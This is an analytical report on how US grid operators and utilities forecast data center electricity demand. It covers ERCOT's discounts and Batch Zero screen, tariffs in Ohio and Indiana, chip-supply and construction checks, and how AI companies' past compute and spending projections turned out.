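In April 2025 ERCOT multiplied its percentages together. A 100 MW data center under contract counted as 49.8 MW, and one with only an officer letter counted as 27.6 MW (100 × 0.498 × 0.554). ERCOT also moved every project back by 180 days. Its adjusted forecast for 2030 kept 37% of the total requested load, according to RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?*

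Lateness alone could produce the 55.4%, even if developers canceled no projects. Suppose the officer-letter projects had due dates spread evenly over 2024 and each started running exactly 220 days late. By the end of February 2025, the 56% due before late July 2024 would be running. At the start of February, the share would be 49%. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many projects are canceled, and ERCOT counted some of the same lateness twice when it added a 180-day delay.

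That makes the discount too harsh for projects that are merely late. But ERCOT measured the discount on projects that were already due and applied it to projects due as late as 2031. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that projects with later start dates face more risks of delay or cancellation, so the discount is too mild for them. Nobody can yet tell which error is larger.

ERCOT reduced the discount within two months. According to *2025 RTP Load Update* (Haesler, 2025), it counted contracts in full and dropped the delay for the 2025 transmission plan, but still counted a data center with only an officer letter at 27.6%. The forecast peak for 2031 fell from 218 GW to between 150 and 156 GW. This cut the total by about 30%, and the growth above the record peak of 85.5 GW by about half. S&P Global reported that the state's regulators approved the change in June 2025, although one commissioner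 complained that she got different numbers when she applied ERCOT's percentages.

ERCOT discounted data center requests more heavily when forecasting for its own budget. It funds itself with a fee on electricity use, so a forecast that is too high would leave it short of money. For that budget, Vegas and colleagues assumed a delay of 365 days and counted officer-letter load at 20% instead of 55.4%. A data center with only a letter then counts for 10% of its request, compared with 27.6% in the other forecast. ERCOT had the same evidence for both forecasts, and the difference reflects which error would be worse for each use.

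In *Long-term Load Forecast for 2025*, Lamb and Morris (2025) showed that the utilities' unadjusted forecasts added up to a 2025 peak of 94 GW, compared with 85.2 GW in 2024. In April 2026, ERCOT (2026) still listed 85.5 GW, from August 2023, as its all-time record, so the peak grew by at most 0.3 GW in 2025. The utilities had forecast nearly 9 GW of growth only months ahead. Weather can change a single summer's peak by several gigawatts, so data center delays may explain only part of the error.

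### The utilities' objections

Oncor, a large Texas utility that owns power lines, asked regulators to reject the discount or apply it utility by utility. Oncor's *Response to ERCOT's Request for Good Cause Exception* (2025) explains that the company had already cut its queue of more than 137,000 MW to a list of 29,546 MW in which it had high confidence. By Oncor's count, ERCOT's method would leave only about 7,000 MW of that list. (ERCOT's two percentages alone would leave about 8,700 MW.)

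Oncor's best argument is that a flat discount gives utilities an incentive to list weaker projects. The discount is the same for a utility that has checked every project as for one that has checked none. If a utility expects 90% of its list to materialize and knows that ERCOT will cut the list by 70%, it has a reason to add enough weaker projects to at least double the list.

Oncor also argued that the sites due in 2022 to 2024 were smaller and less likely to materialize than today's. That may be true, but Oncor did not say how many of the newer projects had opened. Its third argument was that many projects may have been late because no power lines were ready to serve them. If ERCOT then plans for late projects, it will approve lines late, which will delay the projects.

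Oncor's high-confidence list was less strict than it sounds. The company looked for evidence such as two or more of these: a secured preliminary agreement, control of the land, technical drawings, proof of finances, payment of study fees, or a statement that the request wasn't a duplicate. A developer could therefore qualify with just the drawings and the statement, neither of which puts much money at risk. Oncor stands to profit when planners accept its list, but regulators can check it project by project, which they can't do with a flat percentage.

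### Screening projects instead of discounting them

By 2026 the Texas requests had grown far beyond anything ERCOT had measured. In April ERCOT sorted them by stage:

| Stage | GW | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Under review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved but not operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| Total | 445.8 | 100% |

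The 1.3% doesn't show how much of the requested load will eventually be built, because the list runs to 2033 and most of the projects aren't due yet. The 72% is more informative because it covers projects whose developers hadn't yet given ERCOT enough information to begin a review.

The same month, ERCOT published a preliminary forecast of nearly 368 GW of peak demand in 2032, more than four times the record. Grid officials said it was probably an overestimate, according to Texas Public Radio's *ERCOT says state's energy demand is growing* (2026). ERCOT proposed two ways to lower the forecast. One was a new realization rate, based on how many of the computing sites due by March 2026 had started up. The other was to count only projects that qualified for Batch Zero, a study that examines many large loads together.

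Regulators chose Batch Zero in June. ERCOT (2026) reports that commissioners thought it would base planning on actual numbers. To qualify, developers need technical studies, and ERCOT asks a sample of them for proof such as equipment orders, land agreements and contracts with future users (ERCOT, 2026). As of July 28, ERCOT had counted about 205 GW of eligible load and excluded 315 projects that lacked a qualifying study (ERCOT, 2026). The new forecast will use only the part of the 205 GW that ERCOT calls base load.

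A screen like this removes projects that aren't serious, but a serious project may still draw half of what it requested, which is the error a realization ratio corrects. If ERCOT counts the Batch Zero projects at their full size, its forecast could be too high even if they all open on time. The regulators' choice also means planners won't use the updated realization rate, which would have been the first measured on projects from the AI boom.

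Requests reached about 474 GW by August (Data Center Frontier, *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*). That month, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center request in the queue and threatened to deny grid access to projects that don't disclose their owners and finances (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). It aimed to finish the audit by December, and officials warned that the accompanying pause on new connections could affect the next long-term forecast (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

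Demand in Texas is growing. *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026) reports, using EIA figures, that average peak load exceeded a 2023 record in each of the six weeks after late July 2026. That increase is still far short of quadrupling the record in six years.

Rosenberg and colleagues instead built their forecast of Texas data center load from projects that developers had announced publicly, and checked a sample against permits, satellite images and interviews. Until 2027, their forecast stays close to ERCOT's adjusted forecast of April 2025, but it then grows much more slowly. They expect data centers to draw 14.1 GW at the time of the grid's peak in 2035, or 17.4 GW in their high case, up from 2.8 GW in 2025. The 14.1 GW is five times the 2025 load but only about 3% of the 474 GW requested.

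### Charging for requests in Ohio and Indiana

In economic theory, developers file fewer speculative requests when filing costs more. In 2025 Ohio's regulators approved a large-load tariff for AEP Ohio, a utility that serves part of the state. Data center developers now have to show that they can pay. They also have to cover nonrefundable study fees, and pay exit fees if they don't meet their obligations.

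Before the tariff, developers had requested 30 GW, nearly three times AEP Ohio's typical peak of 10.5 GW. Under the tariff they signed contracts for 5.6 GW, in addition to 12.2 GW already under contract, according to RMI.

Many requests never become contracts, even when requesting is free, so the gap between the 30 GW requested and the 5.6 GW contracted doesn't show that the tariff drove away more than 80% of the requests. The percentage also depends on whether the 30 GW included existing contracts. If it didn't, developers signed for 19% of what they had requested. If it did, they signed for 31% of the 17.8 GW that wasn't already under contract.

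AEP Ohio's forecast for 2030, which fell by about a third, allows a fairer comparison because it measures the same thing before and after. Indiana Michigan Power's forecast fell by about half after a 2025 settlement that required long-term financial commitments and regulators' approval for any reduction in contracted capacity.

AEP Ohio had also stopped signing new data center contracts in central Ohio in 2023 because its lines were short of capacity. Requests therefore accumulated for about two years and could not become contracts, and some developers would have given up or built elsewhere even without the tariff. American Electric Power, which owns both utilities, may also have tightened their forecasting methods.

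A nationwide loss of interest is a less likely explanation, because requests in Texas and Georgia kept growing. The evidence suggests that charging for requests removes a substantial share of them, probably at least a third of what had reached the forecasts. Not all of that share was necessarily speculative. A small developer with a sound project may be unable to afford the deposit, and a large one may have moved its project to a state with easier terms, which would lower Ohio's forecast but not national demand.

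More than two thirds of AEP Ohio's contracted load, 12.2 of 17.8 GW, also predates the tariff, so it didn't have to pass the new test. Ohio manufacturers, who gain from a lower forecast, said in February 2026 that AEP was still inflating data center demand even after halving its forecast, according to a Utility Dive article that Rosenberg and colleagues cite. That autumn, Canary Media's *Questionable data center forecasts are driving up Ohio power bills* linked the forecasts to rising electricity prices.

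Other states are adopting similar tariffs. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) reports that people involved see the way utilities earn profits as one complication. A utility that earns a return on new plants has less reason to set terms that drive customers away.

### Georgia and the PJM region

In May 2026, Georgia Power's list of proposed projects held more than 68 GW of possible demand by 2032, about four times the highest peak in the utility's history. More than 60 GW of that was still in an early technical review, with no binding contract or financial commitment. Building everything on the list would add over 11 GW a year for five years, compared with about 0.1 GW a year from large projects before 2021.

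Georgia Power doesn't forecast that all 68 GW of requested load will arrive, so counting all of it as a forecasting error would be unfair. The roughly 8 GW that is past the early stage is the useful number. A news story that reports the 68 GW as demand overstates the committed load by a factor of more than eight.

The eastern grid operator PJM lowered its forecast in January 2026 and changed which projects it counts. It now counts a project due within three years only if the project has a firm commitment, such as an agreement to take electric service or a construction commitment. It counts only part of a later project that hasn't reached milestones such as control of its land.

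The new rules probably make PJM's forecast for the next three years more reliable than its forecast for later years, because fewer uncommitted projects can enter the near-term total. Applying the full Texas discount to those three years would correct twice for projects that PJM has already removed. But the smaller forecast isn't proof of better accuracy, and PJM can't test the rules until the projects it accepted are due to start operating.

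### Duplicate requests

Utilities and grid operators take duplicate requests seriously. In 2025 ERCOT stopped counting officer letters from companies that only own transmission lines, unless the utility with the right to serve the area confirmed the load. In its comments on ERCOT's plan, STEC, a Texas power cooperative, raised the issue of duplicate forecast loads across its members' territories. AEP Texas requires developers to disclose overlapping requests. A recent Pennsylvania law gives state regulators access to contracts between utilities and their customers, partly to keep several territories from counting the same project.

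None of this is a count of duplicate requests. Rosenberg and colleagues came closest to checking. ERCOT gave them a log of 244 connection requests, and they examined 40 in detail, concluding that those 40 contained most of the viable projects. Many of the large projects with later start dates had no identifying information. The rest of the log was therefore mostly duplicates, speculation or projects too vague to judge, and the evidence doesn't show how many were of each kind.

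The queue is also too large for most of it to be additional demand. About 90% of the 474 GW requested in Texas, or roughly 427 GW, is for data centers. BloombergNEF's forecast, one of the highest, is 207 GW of data centers nationwide by 2033. Even if all of them were in Texas, more than half of the capacity requested in the state would go unbuilt.

The right discount depends on why requests exceed the load that arrives. When the cause is duplicate requests, a discount that works for a national forecast can be badly wrong for any one utility. If a developer files one project in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, dividing the requested load by three corrects the national total, but one of the three utilities will get the full load and the others will get none. A utility that plans for a third of the project will have too much capacity in two cases out of three and too little in the other.

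### The 96% load factor

The utilities' forecasts imply a 96% load factor for new load, but Dominion's large data centers have a load factor of 82%, which is another reason to doubt the forecasts.

If the peak forecast is right, the energy forecast is too high. For the 90 GW of growth from data centers:

- at 96%: 90 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.96 = 757 TWh a year
- at 82%: 90 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.82 = 646 TWh a year

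The load factor shows that the energy and peak forecasts are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. The energy forecast would need to be cut by 15% if it is too high, but if the peak forecast is too low instead, utilities would need 17% more capacity for the same energy.

Texas data suggests an innocent explanation. Grid planners care about how much a customer draws when the whole grid peaks, and some customers cut back at that hour. Crypto mines in Texas reduce their use by about half on summer afternoons. By the estimate of Rosenberg and colleagues, Texas data centers, including crypto mines, used 25,177 gigawatt-hours in 2025 and drew 2.8 GW at the time of the grid's peak:

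25,177 / (2.8 × 8,760) = 1.03

The load factor can exceed 100% here only because the sites' demand peaks at a different time from the grid's. The forecast by Rosenberg and colleagues implies that the figure will fall to 86% by 2035 as AI data centers replace crypto mines. A national figure of 96% is probably too high unless many new data centers agree to cut their power use at peak hours.

### Signed contracts and existing peaks

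Utilities reply that their forecasts increasingly rest on contracts. AEP Texas has 41 GW of contracted additions through 2030, 88% of it from data centers and crypto mines, according to Data Center Frontier. These contracts are much better evidence of future load than a place in a queue, because the utility's criteria include proof of financial capability or commitment, upfront payment for construction, a study fee and control of the site.

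The contracts still look high beside the best independent estimate. AEP Texas's contracts include about 36 GW for data centers, more than the roughly 32 GW by which Rosenberg and colleagues expect installed data center capacity to grow across the whole ERCOT region between 2025 and 2030, from 10.2 to 42.0 GW. Their project data dates from July 2025, so they may have missed a real surge. Or many contracted sites may open late or smaller than planned. AEP says that timing depends on the availability of resources.

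Even the firmer numbers are large compared with what these grids serve today:

| Grid or utility | Requests | Firmer figure | Firmer figure relative to existing peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | 474 GW | 205 GW eligible for Batch Zero | 2.4 times |
| AEP Ohio | 30 GW | 17.8 GW under contract through 2035 | 1.7 times |
| Georgia Power | over 68 GW | about 8 GW past early review | about half |
| Indiana Michigan Power | not given | 3.2 GW forecast for 2030 | about two thirds |

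If AEP Ohio's contracted sites all open but draw half of their capacity, as the Texas sites did, they will add 8.9 GW, or 85% of the utility's typical peak. The Texas ratio may be too low for Ohio. Developers in Texas had little reason to limit their requests when they applied, while a developer that has to pay for unused capacity will request less spare capacity. A planner in Ohio who cut the contracted capacity by half, and then further to ERCOT's 27.6% of the original total, would prepare for 4.9 GW and could end up several gigawatts short.

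## Checking demand forecasts against chip supply and construction

A data center needs chips, a building and a power supply. Analysts can estimate how much of each the world can provide, and a forecast that would require more is too high, whoever made it.

### The London Economics chip calculation

In July 2025 London Economics International compared forecasts of US data center demand with the number of AI chips that the world's factories could make. The calculation uses public numbers and has four steps:

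1. Add up the regional forecasts. Grid operators and utilities covering 77% of the US power market expected data center growth of 57 GW from 2025 through 2030, or 9.5 GW a year.
2. Estimate the power that each chip needs, including cooling, storage and networking. This comes to just over 1,500 watts in 2025 and 1,750 watts in 2030.
3. Divide the growth by the power per chip. The forecasts require about 5.8 million new chips a year.
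4. Compare that with world output. Chip makers shipped 3.85 million AI chips in 2023, and London Economics International projected 7.9 million for 2030. All the chips made from 2025 through 2030 could use 63 GW.

Meeting the US forecasts would therefore take 57 / 63, or 90%, of the world's new chip supply. Because the United States buys less than half of the world's chips, London Economics International concluded that developers had requested power for more data centers than they planned to build.

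Several of its choices made the forecasts easier to meet. It used the low end when a region's forecast was a range, and it left out the 23% of the market for which it found no data. It also allowed generously for equipment other than AI chips, which lowers the number of chips needed per gigawatt.

### The same calculation with newer chip data

The result depends mostly on the fourth step. London Economics International took its growth rates from forecasts for the whole chip industry, which also makes chips for phones and cars. It chose rates near the top of the range: 19% for 2024, 11% for 2025, and 10% or less after that. Sales of AI chips have grown much faster.

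Running every AI chip sold from 2022 through 2025 would take about 30 GW, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (Epoch AI puts the 2023 surge at roughly sixfold). Electricity demand grows more slowly than that because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's data centers provide a rough conversion. Their computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while their power capacity tripled, as Epoch AI estimates. Each watt therefore did about a third more computing every year:

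2.5 / (4 / 3) = 1.9

At that rate, the power needed by new chips nearly doubles each year. If it doubled every year through 2025, the 30 GW would split into about 2, 4, 8 and 16 GW, with the 16 GW coming from chips sold in 2025. London Economics International's figures imply only 7.7 GW for that year.

The table keeps its 57 GW of US growth and changes only the growth of chip supply:

| Growth of chip supply | World supply, 2025 to 2030 | Share the US forecasts need |
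|---|---|---|
| London Economics International's rates throughout | 63 GW | 90% |
| Estimated actual growth through 2025, then its rates | 132 GW | 43% |
| Estimated actual growth through 2026, then its rates | 211 GW | 27% |

Two years of faster growth are enough to overturn the result, even if growth then drops back to about 10% a year.

Part of the difference comes from how much power is allowed for other equipment. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's rated power by 2.5, while London Economics International's figures imply a multiplier of about 2.0. With the lower multiplier, the last two shares rise to 53% and 33%. The chip counts are also uncertain. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. If the true supply were at the bottom of such a range, the 27% share would rise to 40%.

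The 50% benchmark was also too low. London Economics International based it on purchases of all kinds of chips and on existing data centers. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that warns against exporting advanced chips to China, puts the US share at roughly 75%.

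Utilities have raised their forecasts since that calculation, to about 90 GW of data center growth between 2025 and 2030. If 72% of the chips sold from 2026 through 2030 go to the United States, they could use:

- 84 GW, if growth slowed to London Economics International's rates after 2025
- 141 GW, if it slowed to them after 2026

The higher figure is more realistic, because 2026 is nearly over and sales haven't slowed that much. Some new chips will replace old ones instead of adding demand, but replacing the US share of every AI chip sold through 2025 would take about 22 GW, leaving 119 GW. Chip supply therefore doesn't rule out the utilities' 90 GW.

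BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) also finds enough chips. In its chip-based scenario, developers add 325 GW of data center capacity worldwide between 2023 and 2033, including 207 GW in the United States. (Walton reports the 207 GW as total US demand, but BloombergNEF describes it as added capacity.) BloombergNEF treats this scenario as an upper bound and expects developers to build 63 GW less by 2033 because there won't be enough power.

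### 90 GW or 65 GW

Wilson and colleagues judged the 90 GW to be about 25 GW too high. They took their figure of 65 GW from the investment bank TD Cowen, which estimated in May 2024 that expected shipments of data center chips would need that much power by 2030.

Wilson and colleagues also cite Cleanview, a company that tracks data center projects. It listed about 60 GW scheduled to open before 2029, although the cutoff is 2030 on another page of the same tally. Cleanview may have missed some projects. They add that other market analysts expected growth well below 90 GW, even though those analysts counted different things.

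One of those analysts, S&P Global, forecast growth closer to the utilities' 90 GW. In late 2025, it expected the power supplied to US data centers to rise from 61.8 GW in 2025 to 134.4 GW in 2030. That growth of 73 GW would call for a 19% discount on the utilities' figure instead of 28%.

The 65 GW was already 18 months old when Wilson and colleagues used it, and analysts have since raised their estimates:

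| Estimate | Date | Growth by 2030 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD Cowen, cited by Wilson and colleagues | May 2024 | 65 GW | Power for expected chip shipments |
| S&P Global | Late 2025 | 73 GW | Power supplied, including crypto mines |
| BloombergNEF | July 2026 | 71 GW | Installed capacity |
| S&P Global, reported by Walton | July 2026 | at least 116 GW | Data center demand |
| Bank of America, reported by Walton | July 2026 | about 125 GW | Electric load over five years |

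(For BloombergNEF and the later S&P Global estimate, growth is the 2030 forecast minus each firm's own figure for 2025.)

Installed capacity is higher than peak load, so the two highest estimates don't necessarily show that the utilities' 90 GW is too low. Inside Climate News' *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition* reports that BloombergNEF counted just over 47 GW of US data centers at the end of 2025, and that data centers use about 5.9% of the country's electricity. The World Resources Institute gives US generation as 4,178 TWh in 2023, so 5.9% is about 247 TWh a year, an average of 28 GW. At Dominion's 82% load factor, the peak would be about 34 GW, or 73% of installed capacity. At the same ratio, BloombergNEF's 71 GW of new capacity would add about 52 GW to peak demand.

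A reader would therefore discount the 90 GW by about 42% if relying on BloombergNEF and not at all if relying on Bank of America. The comparison with market analysts no longer gives a clear answer, and the 25 GW excess is best read as a judgment made in late 2025.

Market analysts' forecasts have also been too low. BloombergNEF's count for 2025 was 16% above its own forecast, and in Texas it counted 8.9 GW after forecasting 7.4 GW. In December 2025 it forecast about 78 GW for 2030, and seven months later it raised that to 118 GW. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) puts the power supplied in 2025 at 64.4 GW, also more than the firm had forecast that June. Neither firm builds power plants, so an interest in building them can't explain why their estimates have risen along with the utilities'.

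### Sites under construction

By October 2025, developers had scheduled 16 US data centers of a gigawatt or more to open in 2026 and 2027, with a combined demand of nearly 30 GW. Wilson and colleagues report that nearly all of them had initial permits but only about half had begun construction.

Whether the other half can open on time depends on how long construction takes. BloombergNEF's averages imply 2.3 years for the largest technology companies and 2.7 years for other developers. At that pace, a site that broke ground in November 2025 would open between early and mid 2028, so about 15 GW would open late. Some of that 15 GW could still open in 2027, because the fastest AI data centers take 12 to 24 months to build and developers can open a campus in stages.

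Delays are more likely at sites with inexperienced developers. Companies that have never built a data center are developing 52 of the 100 largest US projects, and those 52 total 87 GW. The largest technology companies spend about 3 years on a project before construction starts, compared with 5.7 years for other developers. If an inexperienced developer announces a site in 2026 and takes the average time to complete it, the site will open in 2034.

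But very large sites do get built. The record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Satellite images help check what companies say about their sites. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes how Epoch AI tracked two campuses that Amazon built for the AI lab Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. By its estimate, the two held about 750,000 of Amazon's own AI chips in June 2025 and 1.3 million by January 2026. The estimates combine satellite data with Amazon's statements, because satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment but not the chips inside. At the time of publication, the researchers hadn't confirmed that all the chips at the Indiana campus were running.

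### Which checks rely on company announcements

Chip counts based on past sales depend least on announcements. Epoch AI starts from the revenue that chip makers report to investors, and a company that invents revenue risks prosecution. But many of the chip prices come from analysts and news reports, and some delivered chips may not yet have a building to run in. The estimates are least certain for the chips Amazon makes for its own data centers.

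Forecasts of future chip supply are weaker evidence, because they depend on what the industry expects. London Economics International used growth forecasts from the chip industry's trade group and from consultancies, and those forecasts were much too low. TD Cowen's 65 GW was based on expected shipments, and BloombergNEF's chip scenario is based on a sales outlook from Bloomberg's own analysts.

Project trackers rely heavily on announcements. BloombergNEF says the biggest reason for its higher forecast was 101 GW of US projects announced since December 2025, and EPRI includes announced plans in its scenarios. Utilities hear about many of the same projects when developers apply for power. If a tracker and a utility both count a speculative project, their agreement doesn't make it more likely to open. Permits and construction starts are better evidence, because developers have to spend money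 on them and outsiders can check them.

### Shortages of power, memory and equipment

In its World Energy Outlook of November 2026, the IEA named delays in grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment as limits on data center growth. Packaging is the step that joins a processor to the memory beside it, so a shortage of either memory or packaging can delay finished chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that chip counts alone aren't enough to identify which component is limiting production.

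The World Resources Institute lists transformers, switchgear (the equipment that controls and protects circuits) and gas turbines as scarce, and cites an analysis in which power constraints added 24 to 72 months to construction. In June 2026 the consultancy ICF found that PJM and ERCOT, the grids with the most data center growth, had no spare capacity for new demand after 2027 (reported in Howland, 2026, *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030*).

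Discounting a forecast once for each shortage would exaggerate the shortages' effect, because the waits can overlap. Suppose a site must wait 12 months for chips, 30 for a transformer and 48 for a grid connection. If the developer orders everything at the start, the site opens after 48 months, not 90, and ending the chip shortage wouldn't change that date.

The scarcest input can also change over time. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, called chip production a binding constraint in May 2026. BloombergNEF expects that by 2033 power will hold back construction more than chips will. Both can be right, since chip factories and power lines take different amounts of time to expand.

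BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in a year. At that pace, connecting the utilities' 90 GW would take nine years, until 2034, and even 65 GW would take until 2032. To meet BloombergNEF's own forecast for 2035 without connecting sites faster, developers would need to build 48 GW of gas plants at their data centers. They have announced 124 GW of such plants, but only 56% of that capacity has a target date.

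On-site power plants can also make a forecast of grid demand too high, even when the data centers open on time. Wilson and colleagues report that projects with on-site generation account for a third of the planned capacity tracked by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. Some of those sites will still draw power from the grid, but probably less than their full demand.

### Late demand and absent demand

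A shortage can show that a forecast is too high for its date. It can't show that the customers don't exist.

Suppose utilities expect 90 GW of data center growth, spread evenly over the five years to 2030. If every project opens two years late, 54 GW will be running in 2030. The same will be true if 40% of the capacity is never built and the rest opens on time. The right discount for the 2030 forecast is 40% in both cases, but by 2032 the delayed projects will have reached the full 90 GW, while the total in the second case will still be 54 GW.

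Wilson and colleagues leave open whether the utilities have overstated the size of the growth or only its timing. The difference matters because a utility that cancels a power plant when its customers are only late will be short of power two years afterward, while one that postpones the plant when the customers aren't real will still build a plant nobody needs. John Wilson still expects about 140 GW of total growth, and Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using 'unrealistically high load factors'* notes that supply delays could push it into the early 2030s. The same article attributes part of the gap to duplicate requests, and that part of the growth would never arrive.

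Evidence about customers is more useful here than evidence about shortages. If the demand weren't real, chips would go unsold and cloud companies would have computing power to spare. But CNAS found that demand in 2026 was exceeding many chip makers' own forecasts, and the Institute for Progress reported that cloud companies were short of computing power that year and facing longer backlogs for new chips. Buyers may inflate their chip orders during a shortage, as developers do with power requests. Still, these reports are fairly strong evidence that demand was real in 2026, though they are little help in predicting demand in 2030.

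Cancellations so far suggest the same conclusion. A BloombergNEF analyst told Inside Climate News that developers had canceled 20 US data centers in 2026 by late July, while many more went ahead. However, most of the newly announced capacity was at an early stage, when a developer can let a project lapse without announcing it.

Government decisions can delay demand as well. The EIA lowered its forecast for Texas in August 2026 after the governor halted data center construction, according to Semafor's *US power demand to hit new highs on data center buildout* (2026). The lower forecast reflects what Texas will allow in the next year or two, but the companies may want as much computing power as before.

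A utility can still lose demand permanently if a delay lasts long enough. BloombergNEF lists several ways the gap between chip supply and US construction could close, including sending more chips abroad and buying fewer chips. If a developer gives up waiting for a grid connection in Virginia and builds in another country, world demand for AI doesn't change, but the Virginia utility loses the customer.

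## How AI labs' and chip makers' own projections have turned out

How much power data centers will need depends on how much computing AI companies want. Those companies have published projections since at least 2018, when OpenAI's *AI and compute* charted the computation used to train the largest AI models. Many are now old enough to check. The projections cover four quantities that grow at different rates, so a company can be right about one and far off on another.

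| Quantity | Projection | Outcome | Actual divided by projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | OpenAI, May 2018: a trend of 11.5-fold growth a year | About 4.2-fold a year | 0.13 after two years |
| Capital spending | Meta, Oct 2022: $34–39 billion in 2023 | $28 billion | 0.77 |
| Capital spending | Meta, Feb 2024: $30–37 billion in 2024 | $39 billion | 1.17 |
| Capital spending | Meta, Jan 2025: $60–65 billion in 2025 | $72 billion | 1.16 |
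| Capital spending | Alphabet, Feb 2025: $75 billion in 2025 | $91 billion | 1.22 |
| Capital spending | Amazon, Feb 2025: about $105 billion in 2025 | $128 billion | 1.22 |
| Capital spending (on Nvidia's products) | Nvidia, four quarterly forecasts for the year to Jan 2026: $207 billion | $216 billion | 1.04 |
| Power capacity | OpenAI and partners, 2025: 10 GW by early 2029 | OpenAI used about 1.9 GW in 2025 | Not due |
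| Power capacity | Anthropic, July 2025: the US needs at least 50 GW for AI by 2028 | Chips for about 22 GW sold by the end of 2025 | Not due |
| Model capability | Anthropic's chief executive, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code within six months | Nearly half at Google in Oct 2025 | Too early |

The ratios are for totals, and they use the midpoint where a company gave a range.

### Training compute

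OpenAI's researchers looked at well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, from AlexNet, an image classifier of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system of 2017. The compute of the largest training run grew more than 300,000-fold over that period and doubled every 3.4 months:

2^(12 / 3.4) = 11.5-fold growth a year

The researchers wrote that cost would eventually limit growth, but that the trend could last "several more years" if companies had enough economic incentive. They did not go as far as forecasting that it would. According to Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, went further and used the trend to argue that "near-term AGI" was plausible. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can.) Garfinkel thought the same data could as easily support the opposite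 conclusion.

Growth was already slowing when OpenAI published the trend. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* puts the slowdown at around 2018 and estimates that the ten largest models of their day grew about 4.2-fold a year from then until May 2024. Anyone who extended OpenAI's trend from May 2018 would have gone wrong quickly:

- after two years: 133-fold growth expected, 18-fold actual
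- after six years: 2.4 million-fold expected, 5,500-fold actual

A reader in 2018 could have seen that the trend had to end. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars and that the world's hardware budget was $1 trillion a year. It concluded that absolute limits "remain far away". But if the largest run used $5 million of hardware and the price of compute halved every two years, the cost of keeping up the trend would grow about eightfold a year and reach $1 trillion in under six years. Two months after OpenAI published the trend, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth "astoundingly fast" and examined what would happen if it continued.

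The choice of models also mattered. OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, which used most of its compute to play simulated games. Epoch AI treats it as an outlier because it makes growth look faster before its release and slower afterward. In 2020, a forecaster would have found that training compute had grown 6.9-fold a year among the ten largest models but 3.2-fold among all notable models. Starting from GPT-3, released in May 2020, the higher rate predicts a model with more than three times GPT-4's training compute by March 2023, while the lower rate predicts one with less than half.

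Growth has been steadier since then. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 1,700 times as much compute as GPT-3, or 4.3-fold growth a year. Training compute for all notable models has grown at a similar rate since 2010, 4.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of that growth to higher spending.

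If readers take the trend as a forecast, OpenAI made a mistake similar to that of the utilities in 1973, which extended a growth rate that was about to fall. It is hard to tell whether OpenAI's stake in large models contributed to the mistake. The company needed investors and staff who believed in such models, but it also published its data and methods and said its estimates could be off by a factor of two or three.

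Even an accurate forecast of training compute wouldn't be a forecast of power demand. In 2018 AI companies used most of their computing for inference, which means running finished models for users. A single model's training run can also grow quickly by taking a larger share of a company's chips, without the company buying many more.

### Capital spending

Publicly traded companies tell investors each quarter what to expect, a practice called guidance. The largest buyers of AI computing spent more than their guidance in both 2024 and 2025. At the start of 2025, guidance from Meta, Alphabet and Amazon totaled about $243 billion for the year, and they spent about $292 billion, or 20% more. Their growth forecast was further off, because they expected to spend $73 billion more than the roughly $169 billion they spent in 2024, and spending rose by $122 billion, or 67% more than forecast.

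Some guidance was too vague to score. In early 2024 Alphabet told investors only that its 2024 spending would be "notably larger" than in 2023. Spending rose by 63%, but a 20% increase might also have fit that description. Amazon said its spending would rise, and it rose by about 60%.

Microsoft is harder to compare with other companies because it gives most of its guidance one quarter ahead and its financial year ends in June. In January 2025 it said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in the year to June. Its total capital spending that year was $88 billion, which includes spending on things other than AI data centers. In July 2025 Microsoft expected its spending to grow more slowly over the next year than over the previous one, but by October it expected faster growth.

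Outside analysts' forecasts were even lower than the companies' guidance. For 2025, analysts expected Alphabet to announce about $58 billion, but it announced $75 billion and spent $91 billion. For 2026, they expected about $120 billion from Alphabet and about $147 billion from Amazon. Alphabet announced $175 billion to $185 billion, and Amazon announced about $200 billion. A reader who discounted the companies' guidance, or trusted the analysts because they had less at stake, would have made a worse forecast in each case.

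Meta's guidance for 2023 was much too high, though. In October 2022 it planned to spend $34 billion to $39 billion the next year, with AI accounting for nearly all of the increase. Its shares fell sharply, it cut costs, and it spent $28 billion. Guidance since then has been too low, but that record covers only two years of a single boom. A slowdown could lead several companies at once to spend far less than they forecast, as Meta did.

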